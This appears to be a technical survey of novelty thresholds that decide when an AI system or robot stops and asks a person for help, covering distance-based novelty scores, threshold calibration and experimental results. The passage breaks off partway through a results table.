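# Novelty thresholds for deciding when an AI system should ask a human for an explanation

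## What it means for a system to ask when an input is unfamiliar

A novelty threshold is a limit on how unfamiliar an input may be before an AI system stops and asks a person for help. Systems need one because most machine-learning models return an output for any input. A model that learned to detect people in corridors will still report whether people are present in a workshop full of machines, often with as much apparent confidence as before. A system with a novelty threshold first measures how far a new input is from those it has already handled, and asks a person for help if that distance exceeds the threshold.

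The arrangement runs as a loop:

1. The system turns the input, which may be an image, a sentence or a set of sensor readings, into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The space of all such vectors is its feature space.
2. It compares the vector with a reference set, the stored inputs that stand for what it has seen before, and computes a novelty score, a number that rises as the input departs from that set.
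3. It compares the score with the threshold.
4. Below the threshold it acts. Above it, it asks.
5. It stores the answer, so that the next input of the same sort scores lower.

Errors in step 3 are either false alarms, in which a familiar input scores too high and triggers an unnecessary request, or misses, in which a novel input scores too low and the system acts on it without asking. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms and the request rate, which is the share of inputs on which the system asks. The asking policy is the complete rule, including what the loop leaves open, such as what to ask and what to do if nobody replies.

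### One robot, taken through the loop

In *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020) applied every step to a robot whose job is to find people indoors. The person has a small role, which is to tell the robot whether it can do its job when it reaches a place it does not recognise.

The camera image goes through MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network light enough to run on a moving platform, and comes out as a feature vector. The robot finds the nearest vector among the environments it has stored and converts the distance *d* into a probability that it knows the place:

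P(known) = exp(−*d*² / *S*²)

Unlike a novelty score, P(known) falls as a place becomes less familiar. It is 1 for a place identical to a stored one and approaches 0 with distance, so the robot asks when it is too low. The constant *S* determines how quickly it falls. Burghouts and colleagues matched scenes from MIT Places, a large database of photographs, with their nearest neighbours (a park with a forest, for example) and set *S* so that these pairs get a probability of one half on average. A probability of one half corresponds to a distance of about 0.83 *S*, and at twice *S* the probability is below 0.02. The photographs determine only the scale of the score, and the designers set the threshold in advance. Many other systems choose the threshold from data, using a calibration set of familiar inputs kept separate from the reference set.

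The trial used images that a robot had recorded while driving through an office building. At the start the robot has no stored vectors, so P(known) is 0 and it immediately asks whether it is competent. The person says yes, because people in the corridor stand upright in plain view. The robot stores the vector with that answer and passes through the remaining corridors without another question. It asks again when it enters a lab room, and the person says no, because chairs and desks hide the people there and many of them are sitting. On a second pass over the same route, the robot asks nothing about its competence.

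The robot may still have to call for help in the lab, though, because it now recognizes the room and has a record of failing there. So familiarity ends requests prompted by novelty, but it can lead to requests prompted by known failures. The trial is weak evidence because it used recorded images from one route with two kinds of room, and the second pass covered ground the robot had just been over. Burghouts and colleagues name a user study as the next step.

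### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Machines could flag unfamiliar inputs long before they could ask about them. *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation* (Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, 2000) describes a wheeled robot with a filter modelled on habituation, the fading of an animal's response to a repeated stimulus. The filter assigned each set of 16 sonar readings to one of 100 clusters. Every cluster had a connection whose strength began at 1 and dropped each time the cluster came up, to a floor of about 0.05. That strength was the novelty score, and it depended on how often the robot had met something similar. Plain wall therefore soon scored low, while doorways took longer because they were rarer and the robot saw them from many angles.

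In an experiment by Marsland and colleagues, a robot drove the same ten metres of corridor six times, learning on every other run. By the last run, its novelty score never rose above 0.12. When the experimenters opened a door, the score peaked at 0.65, but after two more learning runs the open door also scored low. The robot did not ask anyone about the door. The researchers intended the method for inspection, where a robot would train its novelty filter in a part of a building known to be sound and then mark whatever differs elsewhere.

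They also defined novelty as what the robot had not seen "in the current context", rather than what it had never seen at all. An input can be unfamiliar by one of these measures and familiar by the other. Suppose somebody spends an hour with an AI assistant on a tax return and then asks about antibiotics. The question is very familiar relative to the assistant's training data but far from anything in the last hour. In a long session on an obscure legal dialect, by contrast, every page is far from the training data but close to the page before it. The loop is the same in both cases except for the reference set, but the sensible question is different. When an input is unlike the training data, the system should ask something like "what is this?", and when it is unlike the current context, "is this still part of the same job?"

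Bing Liu's group did much to connect novelty detection with asking. In *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021) proposed that a deployed system should detect what it has not seen, get the right answer from people around it and learn from that, with no engineer involved. Their running example is a hotel robot that greets guests it recognises by name. When a new face scores above the novelty threshold, the robot asks the guest's name, takes some pictures and stores them under the answer, "David". They explicitly classed a known thing in an unlikely place as a surprise, not a novelty. In a later version, *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) included it as a second type of novelty. They call something the system has never seen an absolute novelty, and a known thing *x* a contextual novelty when its probability in the present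 context *Q*, written P(*x*|*Q*), is very low, such as a deer in a crowded city street.

The later version also checks whether a novel input is relevant before responding to it. For example, a new piece of furniture in the lobby may be novel, but the robot should not greet it.

Most of this is a proposal. The working example is a chatbot that carries out typed commands, though Liu and colleagues say it handles only simple ones. When it cannot interpret "turn off the light in the kitchen", it offers a few actions and learns to link the command to the one the user picks. It asks when it fails to understand a command, so it does not measure distance in the strict sense. It does limit how many questions it asks, to avoid annoying people. This is an early, modest recognition of interruption cost, meaning the time, effort and irritation that a request imposes on the person answering. *Lifelong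 and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (Mazumder and Liu, 2022) extends the same scheme to chatbots in general.

### Labels, demonstrations and explanations

When a system asks a human about an unfamiliar input, the human usually doesn't explain anything, but gives a label, which is only the correct output for that one input. The hotel guest's answer, "David", and the robot operator's answer, "not competent", are both labels.

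In another of Liu's examples, a self-driving car meets a black patch on the road unlike any it has on record and asks its passenger what it is. The answer "That is tar" is a label. Taking the wheel and steering round the patch would be a demonstration, which shows the correct action or sequence of actions. Robots taught by Confidence-Based Autonomy, a well-known method, ask for demonstrations. Saying "fresh tar is slippery, so slow down for anything black and shiny" would be an explanation. It gives a reason and a relevant feature, which the car could apply to oil or wet leaves without asking again.

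A label can appear to generalise in the same way. In the trial by Burghouts and colleagues, a single "competent" label covered all the remaining corridors. This happened because the corridors were close together in the feature space; the person did not tell the robot *why* corridors suit it. If the network had placed the lab room close to the corridor, the label would have been wrongly applied there too. The second method in the same paper comes closer to explanation. It starts from statements such as "is not competent in nature environments" and works out, from how places look and how their names relate in meaning, that the statement also applies to a park. Such a statement is a rule with a scope, but experts supply it before the robot sets out rather than in answer to a question.

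A study in which people supplied labels is evidence about when to ask for labels. The same threshold may not be right for explanations, because an explanation takes longer to give and may make many later questions unnecessary.

### Three reasons to ask

Unfamiliarity is only one reason for a system to turn to a person, and with language it may not be the commonest. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, a test set of about 12,000 queries for language models, have examples that separate the cases well:

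- "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast." Google makes a Chromecast and Samsung makes a Chromebook. A model that has met only those two should ask what the user means. The input is unfamiliar.
- "Tell me about the source of Nile." This could be the origin of the river or a board game called *Source of the Nile*. Both may be well known to the model. The input is familiar but ambiguous.
- "Tell me how to reach New York." Every word is clear, but the answer depends on where the traveller starts. A needed fact is missing.

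Zhang and colleagues classify all of these as ambiguity, as is common in work on search and dialogue. But with a novelty threshold, the differences between them determine whether the system asks. A request for directions to New York is close to thousands of others in any reference set, so its novelty score is near zero and the system will answer without asking, even though it needs to know the starting point.

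*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can decline to predict. It distinguishes novelty rejection, where the example is too unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and output. More training data can fill the gaps that make an input novel, but it often doesn't resolve ambiguity. For example, two classes may overlap because the data lack the feature that would tell them apart, and more examples would not supply that missing fact. The survey also notes that a filter that works separately from the predictor and only compares inputs with the training set can typically handle only novelty.

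Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops and turns to its user. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by collecting diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%), obtaining missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval before an action (11%). Unfamiliarity is not on the list, but this is weak evidence that it plays no part, because Claude itself sorted the cases and the categories describe what each stop was for. An unfamiliar code base could well lie behind some of the choices offered. Still, missing facts and unsettled preferences account for a large part of the list, and approval is a separate reason, since an agent may need permission even for an action it has performed many times.

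Some missing facts don't justify interrupting the user. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* notes that an agent can often look up missing information, but only the user can settle questions of preference or intent.

A system may detect a reason to ask and still not ask. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that the chat models of the time were poor at identifying ambiguous queries. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a different failure, in which language models recognise ambiguity when told to judge a query but rarely ask for clarification when they simply receive it. Supplying retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the query was ambiguous. Step 4 of the loop therefore needs its own design, even when the score in step 2 is good.

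### New in the world, new to the sensors, new for the task

Even when unfamiliarity is the right reason to ask, it can be in the world, in the system's observations or in the system's own recognition. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) gives a separate test for each. World novelty means that the present state of the world differs by more than some threshold from every state experienced so far. Observation novelty applies the same kind of test to sensor input. Agent novelty means that the system's own recognition function maps the input to no familiar state. The framework also measures regret, the extra loss from the system's action compared with the best action available, and regret can be zero even for something thoroughly new.

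Boult and colleagues worked this out on CartPole, a standard simulated exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The program receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, but not the strength of gravity or the force of its own push. The researchers took a near-optimal program that does not learn and changed the simulated world without updating the program's assumptions about it. When they changed the pushing force, the cart's movements departed measurably from what the program's model predicted. To their surprise, performance hardly suffered until the force became too weak to counter gravity or so strong that one push threw the pole over. Moderate changes to gravity did no harm either. A steady sideways force on the cart did reduce performance, and a stronger force reduced it further, because it changes which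 way the program should push.

The mismatches have different consequences for a system that asks. If there were a second cart that the sensors did not register, a change in it would be what Boult and colleagues call imperceptible novelty, and the system would not ask about it at any threshold. A transmission glitch in a scene the camera has viewed before is faux novelty. The observation is new but the world is the same, so the likely result is a false alarm. The altered pushing force is a real change, so a question about it would not be a false alarm, but the answer would improve nothing. Boult and colleagues call this managed novelty, and a policy based only on distance will use human attention on it.

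*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) looks for anomalies in the feature space of a robot's control policy, arguing that they are a better sign of coming failure than anomalies in the raw camera image. The method needs only a few successful runs for training and calibration. It warns that the task is about to fail, but a designer would still have to decide whether that warning should prompt a question to a person.

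## Measuring how far an input lies from what the system knows

There are several formulas for the novelty score, and two of them can rank the same pair of inputs in opposite orders, so the choice of formula affects which inputs the system asks a person to explain. Most of these formulas come from research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data.

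### Distance to stored inputs

The simplest score is the distance from a new input *x* to the closest input *r* in the reference set *R*:

*s*₁(*x*) = min *d*(*x*, *r*) over all *r* in *R*

Here *d* is usually Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors. To get it, the system squares the difference in each feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, built this score into agents that learn by trial and error. The agent stores situations, each with an action to take. If the nearest stored situation lies within a set distance of a new one, the agent treats the new situation as known and has an action for it. Otherwise it treats the situation as unknown, and a cautious baseline controller takes over. They tested the method on car parking, pole balancing,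 helicopter hovering and business management. Euclidean distance is useful where the value of a situation changes smoothly, so that nearby situations should be treated similarly. García and Fernández acknowledged that many problems are not like this, and chose four in which other researchers had already used Euclidean distance successfully.

A single stray input in the reference set can make everything around it look familiar. The distance to the *k*-th nearest stored input is less fragile, because a region then counts as familiar only if it holds at least *k* stored inputs:

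*s*ₖ(*x*) = the *k*-th smallest of the distances *d*(*x*, *r*)

A common variant averages the distances to the *k* nearest inputs. Neither version assumes that familiar inputs form any particular shape, which is why researchers proposed the *k*-th neighbour, according to the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025). The drawback, as *ReMaD* (2026) points out, is that comparing every new input with individual stored ones takes a lot of computation when the reference set is large.

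*k* also affects how soon a system stops asking about the same kind of input. The office robot of Burghouts and colleagues used only the nearest neighbour and asked about corridors once. With *k* = 10, it would have kept asking until it had stored ten corridor vectors. To get the protection of a larger *k* without the repeated questions, a designer could store several views of the same place under one answer.

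### Distance measured against ordinary variation

Euclidean distance takes the units of each feature at face value. Mahalanobis distance corrects for how much each feature ordinarily varies. It summarises the reference set by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

*M*(*x*) = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)]

If the features vary independently, this means dividing each feature's deviation from the mean by that feature's standard deviation and then taking the straight-line length as before.

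Suppose a system monitors a pump using two features. Room temperature has a standard deviation of 10, and pipe pressure has a standard deviation of 0.1. Input A comes from a warm day and input B from a day with high pressure.

| Input | Deviation from the mean | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 / 10 = 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |

A is ten times as novel as B by Euclidean distance but only a tenth as novel by Mahalanobis distance. With the threshold at 3, a system using the Euclidean score would ask about the warm room and ignore a pressure five standard deviations above normal. Mahalanobis distance gives the sensible result here, but it would give a silly one if the second feature were the brightness of an indicator light that nobody had ever adjusted. Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to whatever has varied least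 in the past, whether or not it matters.

The same thing happens in feature spaces with hundreds of dimensions. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) split the squared distance into a sum over independent directions, each contributing its squared deviation divided by its variance. They then recomputed the distance using only some of the directions. For one image-recognition network, most of the ability to tell novel images from familiar ones came from the directions with the least variance.

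Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the reference set forms one roughly elliptical cloud. If the inputs form two clusters, the mean lies in the empty space between them, and an input at the mean gets the lowest possible score. The usual remedy for a classifier is to compute the distance to each class mean, using a shared covariance matrix, and take the smallest. *ReMaD* notes that this in turn assumes the classifier has learned to cluster each class. When there are many irregular clusters, distance to neighbours is safer. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses neighbours for software flaws because different types of flaw, projects and patches each occupy their own region.

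Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second term, the squared distance to a single cloud fitted to the whole reference set:

*RM*(*x*) = min over classes *c* of [*M*²(*x*, *c*) − *M*²(*x*, all)]

Grain may put a photograph of a dog far from every class, but it also puts the photograph far from the overall mean. Subtracting the second distance from the first removes much of that effect and leaves mainly the differences that separate the classes. According to the review of 3D applications, this version is better at detecting inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. It needs more than one class, because with only one the two terms are identical and every input scores zero. The relative form therefore doesn't help when the reference set isn't divided into classes, such as the last hour of an unsorted conversation.

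Both Mahalanobis scores take little compute, since the system stores only means and one or two covariance matrices. But when the system learns from an answer, the one new input hardly shifts a mean computed from thousands, so the next input of the same sort scores almost as high and triggers the same question. To prevent this, the designer has to give the answered case its own class, or keep a separate list of answered cases and check new inputs against it by nearest neighbour.

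*VLA-FAIL* (2026) adapts the score to robot policies built on transformers, networks that process an observation as a series of pieces called tokens. It measures Mahalanobis distance at each token position and uses the largest squared value as the score, so that averaging does not hide one odd part of the scene.

### Angle between embeddings

Networks trained on large collections of images or text produce feature vectors, usually known as embeddings, in which items of similar meaning tend to point in similar directions. Designers therefore often compare embeddings by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

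*d*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine distance of 0, though they are 9 apart in a straight line, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Greer and Trivedi (2024), in *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification*, compared photographs of road scenes using the angle rather than the cosine distance. Cosine distance is also easy to combine with nearest-neighbour methods. For example, the score in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) is the cosine distance to the *k*-th nearest training input.

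Using the angle assumes that a vector's length has no bearing on novelty. If the system first scales every vector to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both find the same neighbours. Scaling often helps Mahalanobis distance too, because lengths can vary widely between images and distort the covariance matrix. Janiak and colleagues found that scaling reduced the average error rate across twelve networks from 37.2% to 36.0%. They also tried dividing each vector by its length raised to other powers, but the best power differed so much between networks and test sets that no fixed choice was right for all of them.

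### No score wins on every set of features

The 37.2% comes from a comparison that used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, as familiar inputs and drew novel inputs from five other collections. Janiak and colleagues set the threshold to hold one kind of error at 5% and measured how often each score made the other kind. The *k*-neighbour score averaged 40.1%, and Mahalanobis distance did better on nine of the twelve networks. Relative Mahalanobis distance also averaged 37.2%, though in a wider set of models it brought large gains for those without final training on ImageNet. The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of formula. The error rate of plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from 25.3% on the best network to 45.7% on the worst.

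*COMBOOD* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. On features from the second-to-last layer of an image classifier, nearest-neighbour distance was more accurate and faster than Mahalanobis distance, whether the images differed greatly or only slightly from the training data. Both results can hold if the ranking depends on the features, as the spread between networks suggests. A published ranking is therefore a poor guide to a new system, and the designer has to compare the scores on the features that system will use.

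Novel inputs are harder to detect in text. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares novelty scores on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a large general text collection. It uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On Twitter posts, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.98 and *k*-neighbour distance 0.82. On posts from the forum 4chan, they fell to 0.35 and 0.39, which means that these posts usually scored as *more* familiar than ordinary text from the training collection. The two distances averaged 0.68 and 0.65 over five kinds of novel text, while the paper's own method, which uses attention to pool the embeddings of a text's tokens, averaged 0.87.

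How can a distance run backwards? Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, traced one way. The reference set held ordinary messages, and the novel inputs were hateful ones of similar length. A simple classifier with access to labels could partly separate the two groups (AUROC 0.64), so the features did contain relevant information. Mahalanobis distance from the ordinary messages, using the same nine features, scored 0.44. The hateful messages had a mean farther from the reference, as one would expect, but they lay much closer together than the ordinary messages did. The average squared distance of a group is the sum of two parts:

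average squared distance = squared distance of the group's mean from the reference + spread of the group around its own mean

Novel inputs can score as closer to the familiar mean than familiar inputs do if they vary much less. For example, if familiar inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a single feature, and novel inputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the average squared distance from 0 is 1 for the familiar inputs and 0.26 for the novel ones. A novel input is farther from 0 than a familiar one about 38% of the time. Distance to neighbours doesn't help here, because the novel inputs fall where stored inputs are dense. When Saghir took plain tweets as the reference and ironic ones as novel, both Mahalanobis distance and a ten-neighbour distance tended to rate the ironic tweets as more familiar than the plain ones.

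The effect depends on the task. The same Mahalanobis score reached 0.74 on spam, and on ten further datasets it was clearly better than chance on five and inconclusive on five. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. But a designer cannot tell from the reference set alone whether a kind of novelty will score high or low, because that depends on how tightly the novel inputs cluster. Somebody has to collect examples of inputs that should trigger a question and check that the system asks about them.

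### Choosing what to compare with

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) measures how much the reference set matters when detecting unusual events in surveillance video. It scores test video by its distance from normal footage. When the normal footage came from the same dataset as the test video, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.707. When it came from a different dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.505, about chance level. Mahalanobis distance on the same features fell from 0.704 to 0.497, so the choice of formula made almost no difference. The paper's explanation is that the features mostly describe how a particular place looks, in which case the drop has little to do with the events. A system with a camera in a new building would therefore need normal footage from that building before its novelty score was useful.

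For novelty relative to the current context, the reference set is a window of earlier inputs. Any of the formulas can compare one new input with that window. Gradual change is harder to catch in this way, because each input lies close to the one before it. A two-window test compares a recent batch, say the last 50 inputs, with an earlier batch of 50. The system computes a score for every input in both and then checks whether the two sets of scores could plausibly have come from the same distribution. A standard tool for this is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

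*D* = max over all *t* of |*F*recent(*t*) − *F*earlier(*t*)|

*F*(*t*) is the share of a window's scores at or below *t*, so *D* is the largest gap between the two windows' shares. *D* is 0 for identical sets of scores and 1 for sets whose ranges do not overlap. With *n* and *m* independent scores in the windows, chance alone produces a gap above about 1.36 √((*n* + *m*) / *nm*) less than 5% of the time. For two windows of 50 scores, that limit is 0.27. If 90% of the earlier scores are at or below 2 but only 55% of the recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.35, so the system has grounds to ask whether the job has changed.

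The test should score each input by its distance to the earlier window rather than to the training data. When somebody moves from a tax return to a question about antibiotics, both topics are close to an assistant's training data, so distances to that data are similar in both windows and *D* stays small. When scoring an earlier input, the test should exclude that input from the comparison, because its distance to itself is zero.

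The test also has limits as a trigger for questions. One strange input among 50 can change *D* by at most 0.02, so the test cannot replace a score for single inputs. It assumes independent scores, but the scores of consecutive video frames are strongly dependent. Fifty frames of one corridor add little information to the first, and the test will detect a change whenever the robot turns a corner. Running the test after every input also creates more chances for a false alarm, which the designer has to allow for when choosing the cut-off.

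### Distance and failure in robot policies

A robot should ask for help when it is about to fail, so novelty is useful to it only to the extent that novelty correlates with failure. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) tested this correlation using a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model attempted simulated manipulation tasks from LIBERO, variations on those tasks from LIBERO-plus, and two real tasks for a pair of arms, pulling the lid off a pen and unplugging an ethernet cable. The researchers marked each attempt as a success or a failure, scored every observation with five detectors, and averaged each detector's scores over the attempt.

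The first detector measures the average Euclidean distance from an input to the ten nearest observations in the training data, using features from the model's image encoder. The second applies the same formula to features taken after the language part of the model, and the third applies Mahalanobis distance to the image features. One of the other two detectors uses a variational autoencoder to estimate how probable the image features are, and the other measures how much 16 actions sampled for the same observation differ. AUROC here is the chance that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one.

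| Detector | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus | Pen lid | Ethernet cable | Mean | Mean for single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten neighbours, image features | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Ten neighbours, features after the language model | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis, image features | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
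| Spread of sampled actions | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Distance to neighbours has the best average, with the autoencoder close behind. For a policy that decides when to ask, the last column matters most, because the average over a whole attempt includes everything that happened after the robot went wrong, when it is too late to ask. A robot that asks during the task has only the scores so far, and on single steps the best detector reaches 0.67. O'Mahoney and Havoutis note that an early frame from an attempt that will fail often looks just like one from an attempt that will succeed. The distances also grew during both successful and failed attempts, probably because the endings of tasks vary more than their beginnings. A fixed threshold would therefore produce more false alarms late in a task.

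It is unclear which layer's features work best. Computing the same distance on the language model's output instead of the image encoder's features reduced its average score from 0.82 to 0.57, and on LIBERO its ranking of inputs was reversed. However, *VLA-FAIL* uses features from just before the last layer, on the grounds that they are especially good indicators of unfamiliar input. The two methods also use different formulas, so both need to be tested on the same robot to resolve the disagreement.

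A study of how policies behave far from their training data may explain the weak result for the spread of sampled actions. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers and can therefore give different actions for the same observation. In their artificial task, every observation had four separate ranges of valid action. Each policy learned from 1,000 examples. One policy's training data had 1 action for each of 1,000 observations, another's had 10 actions for each of 100, and a third's had 100 actions for each of 10.

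The researchers then moved away from the training observations in random directions, up to 1.18 times the average distance between two of them, and sampled 1,000 actions at each point. The policies trained on several actions per observation gradually lost the four-way pattern as the distance grew. The single-action policy kept concentrating on one action at every distance. At 58% of the new observations, fewer than 15 of its 1,000 sampled actions were valid, compared with 7% of the training observations. For the other two policies, this was true of under 1% of new observations.

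So the single-action policy was consistent and usually wrong. A system that asked only when sampled actions disagreed would not have asked at most of those points, while the distance to the nearest training observation would have grown steadily. This is a reason to measure distance as well as the spread of outputs, although Chew Chia and colleagues studied how to collect better training data and did not test a rule for asking. The result is also limited to small datasets. With 100,000 examples, the single-action policy was about as good as the others at the training observations.

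### Where distance breaks down

Distance can reflect only what the features record. The pen-lid task was the hardest for most of the detectors in *DistAL*, because the typical failure is a correct grasp that slips, and a camera image does not show the slip. On single steps, the ten-neighbour distance scored 0.56 there, barely better than guessing. A different distance formula would not help much, since the image features contain no information about force, but adding a force sensor might.

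Novelty can be harder to detect when it consists of something missing. Greer and Trivedi took sets of 500 road photographs that shared a property, added one photograph without it, and counted how many images their method set aside as novel, including the added one. Their features came from CLIP, a network trained to match images with written descriptions. The method set aside three images when the added photograph was the only one with a pedestrian, but 88 when it was the only one without. For traffic signs, the corresponding counts were 3 and 35. Greer and Trivedi suggest that this happens because people describe what a scene contains, not what it lacks. The figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers tuned the cut-off for each trial. The asymmetry is still a concern for any system that should ask a human when something expected, such as a guard rail or a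 signature, is missing.

Features irrelevant to the task can also dominate the distance between inputs. In the artificial task of Chew Chia and colleagues, an observation had 16 numbers, and only the first affected which actions were valid. All 16 varied equally, so the other 15 contributed fifteen sixteenths of the average squared distance between observations. Two observations could be far apart even if they required the same action, and quite close even if they didn't. Mahalanobis distance would not help, because the numbers already vary equally. An explanation from somebody who knows that only the first number matters would help.

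Length often confounds novelty scores for text. Saghir tested a score that tracks how a language model's internal features spread and drift. It distinguished spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.92, but this fell to 0.53 among messages of similar length. A system using that score would mostly have asked about messages of unusual length.

Replacing numerical features with words makes such problems easier to spot but doesn't remove them. The robot in *Cognitive Agentic AI*, by Ghamati, Amirabdollahian and colleagues, describes what its camera records in keywords and judges how familiar a task is by how well they match the keywords stored for known tasks. In the paper's example for the task of drinking, "stairs" came up 1,200 times and "cup" only 600, presumably because of where people stood in the training videos. A video of a person on a staircase will therefore partly match the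 keywords for drinking. The researchers found that related words sometimes produced false matches. When a task is novel, the robot uses the response from the most similar known task instead of asking a person.

Even when every feature is relevant, having many of them makes distances more alike. If each feature is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, two random points in 2 dimensions are on average 0.52 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average distance rises to 1.6 in 16 dimensions and 9.2 in 512, but the standard deviation stays at about 0.24. The standard deviation therefore falls from nearly half of the average distance to less than 3% of it, and the nearest stored input is hardly nearer than the farthest. In 512 dimensions, changing a single feature across its whole range adds only about 0.05 to a typical distance, much less than the standard deviation. The effect is weaker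 in real embeddings, because their features are correlated and the data vary in far fewer directions than there are dimensions. In a study by Janiak and colleagues, the estimated number of directions in which the familiar data vary around each point was one of the two properties of that data that best predicted how well Mahalanobis distance would work.

The remaining failure occurs when the scene looks the same but the right action has changed. If somebody tells a robot to fetch the blue cup instead of the red one, the camera image stays the same, and so does any distance computed from it. LIBERO-plus includes changes to the wording of instructions and the layout of objects, and *DistAL* offers indirect evidence about their effects. After using distance as a detector, O'Mahoney and Havoutis retrained the policy with a reward for observations close to the training data. Success rose from 41.5%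 to 66.7% with altered camera positions and from 89.3% to 100% with altered textures, both of which change the image a great deal. Success fell from 77.8% to 64.0% with altered layouts and from 76.6% to 65.6% with altered instructions.

These figures are success rates of a retrained policy, not detector scores, and distance alone cannot explain the falls. Retraining with a plain reward for success or failure produced almost the same falls, to 64.0% and 65.2%. The researchers attribute this to changes that leave the scene close to the training data but alter the correct behaviour, so that neither reward could separate good attempts from bad ones early on. If that is right, a novelty threshold on image features would miss the same cases. Adding the instruction to the feature vector would at least make new instructions detectable, but a familiar instruction in a familiar-looking scene could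 still require a different action.

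## Setting and adjusting the threshold

A novelty score ranks inputs from familiar to strange, but the system needs a threshold to decide when to ask. Designers usually choose alarm thresholds by hand, as *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) notes, and learn the false alarm rate only once the system is in use. They can instead compute the threshold from the stored inputs, from a separate set of familiar inputs, or from the answers people give while the system runs.

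### Three times the usual spacing

Confidence-Based Autonomy is a method of teaching by demonstration in which the learner decides when it needs a demonstration. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) sets the method's distance threshold at three times the average distance between a stored input and its nearest neighbour.

Suppose the stored inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so the average is 1 and the threshold is 3. A new input at (3, 3) is 2.83 from the nearest stored input, so the system doesn't ask for an explanation, but it does ask about an input at (4, 3), which is 3.61 away.

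This rule adjusts to the scale of the features, so the designer doesn't need to know what counts as a large distance. But it is sensitive to how the stored inputs are spread. If the system stores (4, 3) along with the teacher's answer, the average rises to 1.52 and the threshold to 4.56, so one answer about an unusual input makes the system less likely to ask about any new input. Near-duplicates lower the threshold. If every corner has a copy 0.01 away, the threshold falls to 0.03 and the system will ask about the centre of the square. A robot that stores several camera frames a second will collect many near-duplicates.

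The learner begins with nothing stored and asks about everything. Each time it completes an action, it goes through these steps:

1. It reads its sensors and finds the distance *d* to the nearest stored input.
2. Its classifier proposes an action, with a confidence *c*.
3. If *d* is below the distance threshold and *c* is above a confidence threshold, it carries out the action.
4. Otherwise it stops and requests a demonstration.
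5. When the teacher responds, it stores the input with the demonstrated action, retrains the classifier, recomputes both thresholds and performs the action.

If nobody responds, the learner stays still but keeps reading its sensors and repeating the tests, so it can resume by itself if the scene changes to a familiar one. This works only where the learner can stop, which Chernova and Veloso assume.

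The confidence test catches inputs that are familiar but ambiguous, such as situations where the teacher has acted differently at different times. It can't replace the distance test. If the stored inputs form a ring, for example, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle, far from anything the teacher has demonstrated. To set the confidence threshold, the learner holds back some demonstrations, classifies them, and uses its average confidence on those it got wrong. It sets a separate threshold for each decision boundary, because a value that is too strict for one action can be too lax for another.

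Chernova and Veloso tested the method on a simulated highway. The learner drives at a fixed 60 mph among slower cars, and can only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. Its four inputs are its lane and the distance to the nearest car in each of three lanes. All five methods they compared began with the same 300 demonstrations. The collision rate is the share of time the trained learner spent touching another car on a test drive. A car that drove straight down the middle lane would have a collision rate of 30%.

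| How the learner got its demonstrations | Demonstrations | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose what to demonstrate | 1,300 | 2.7% |
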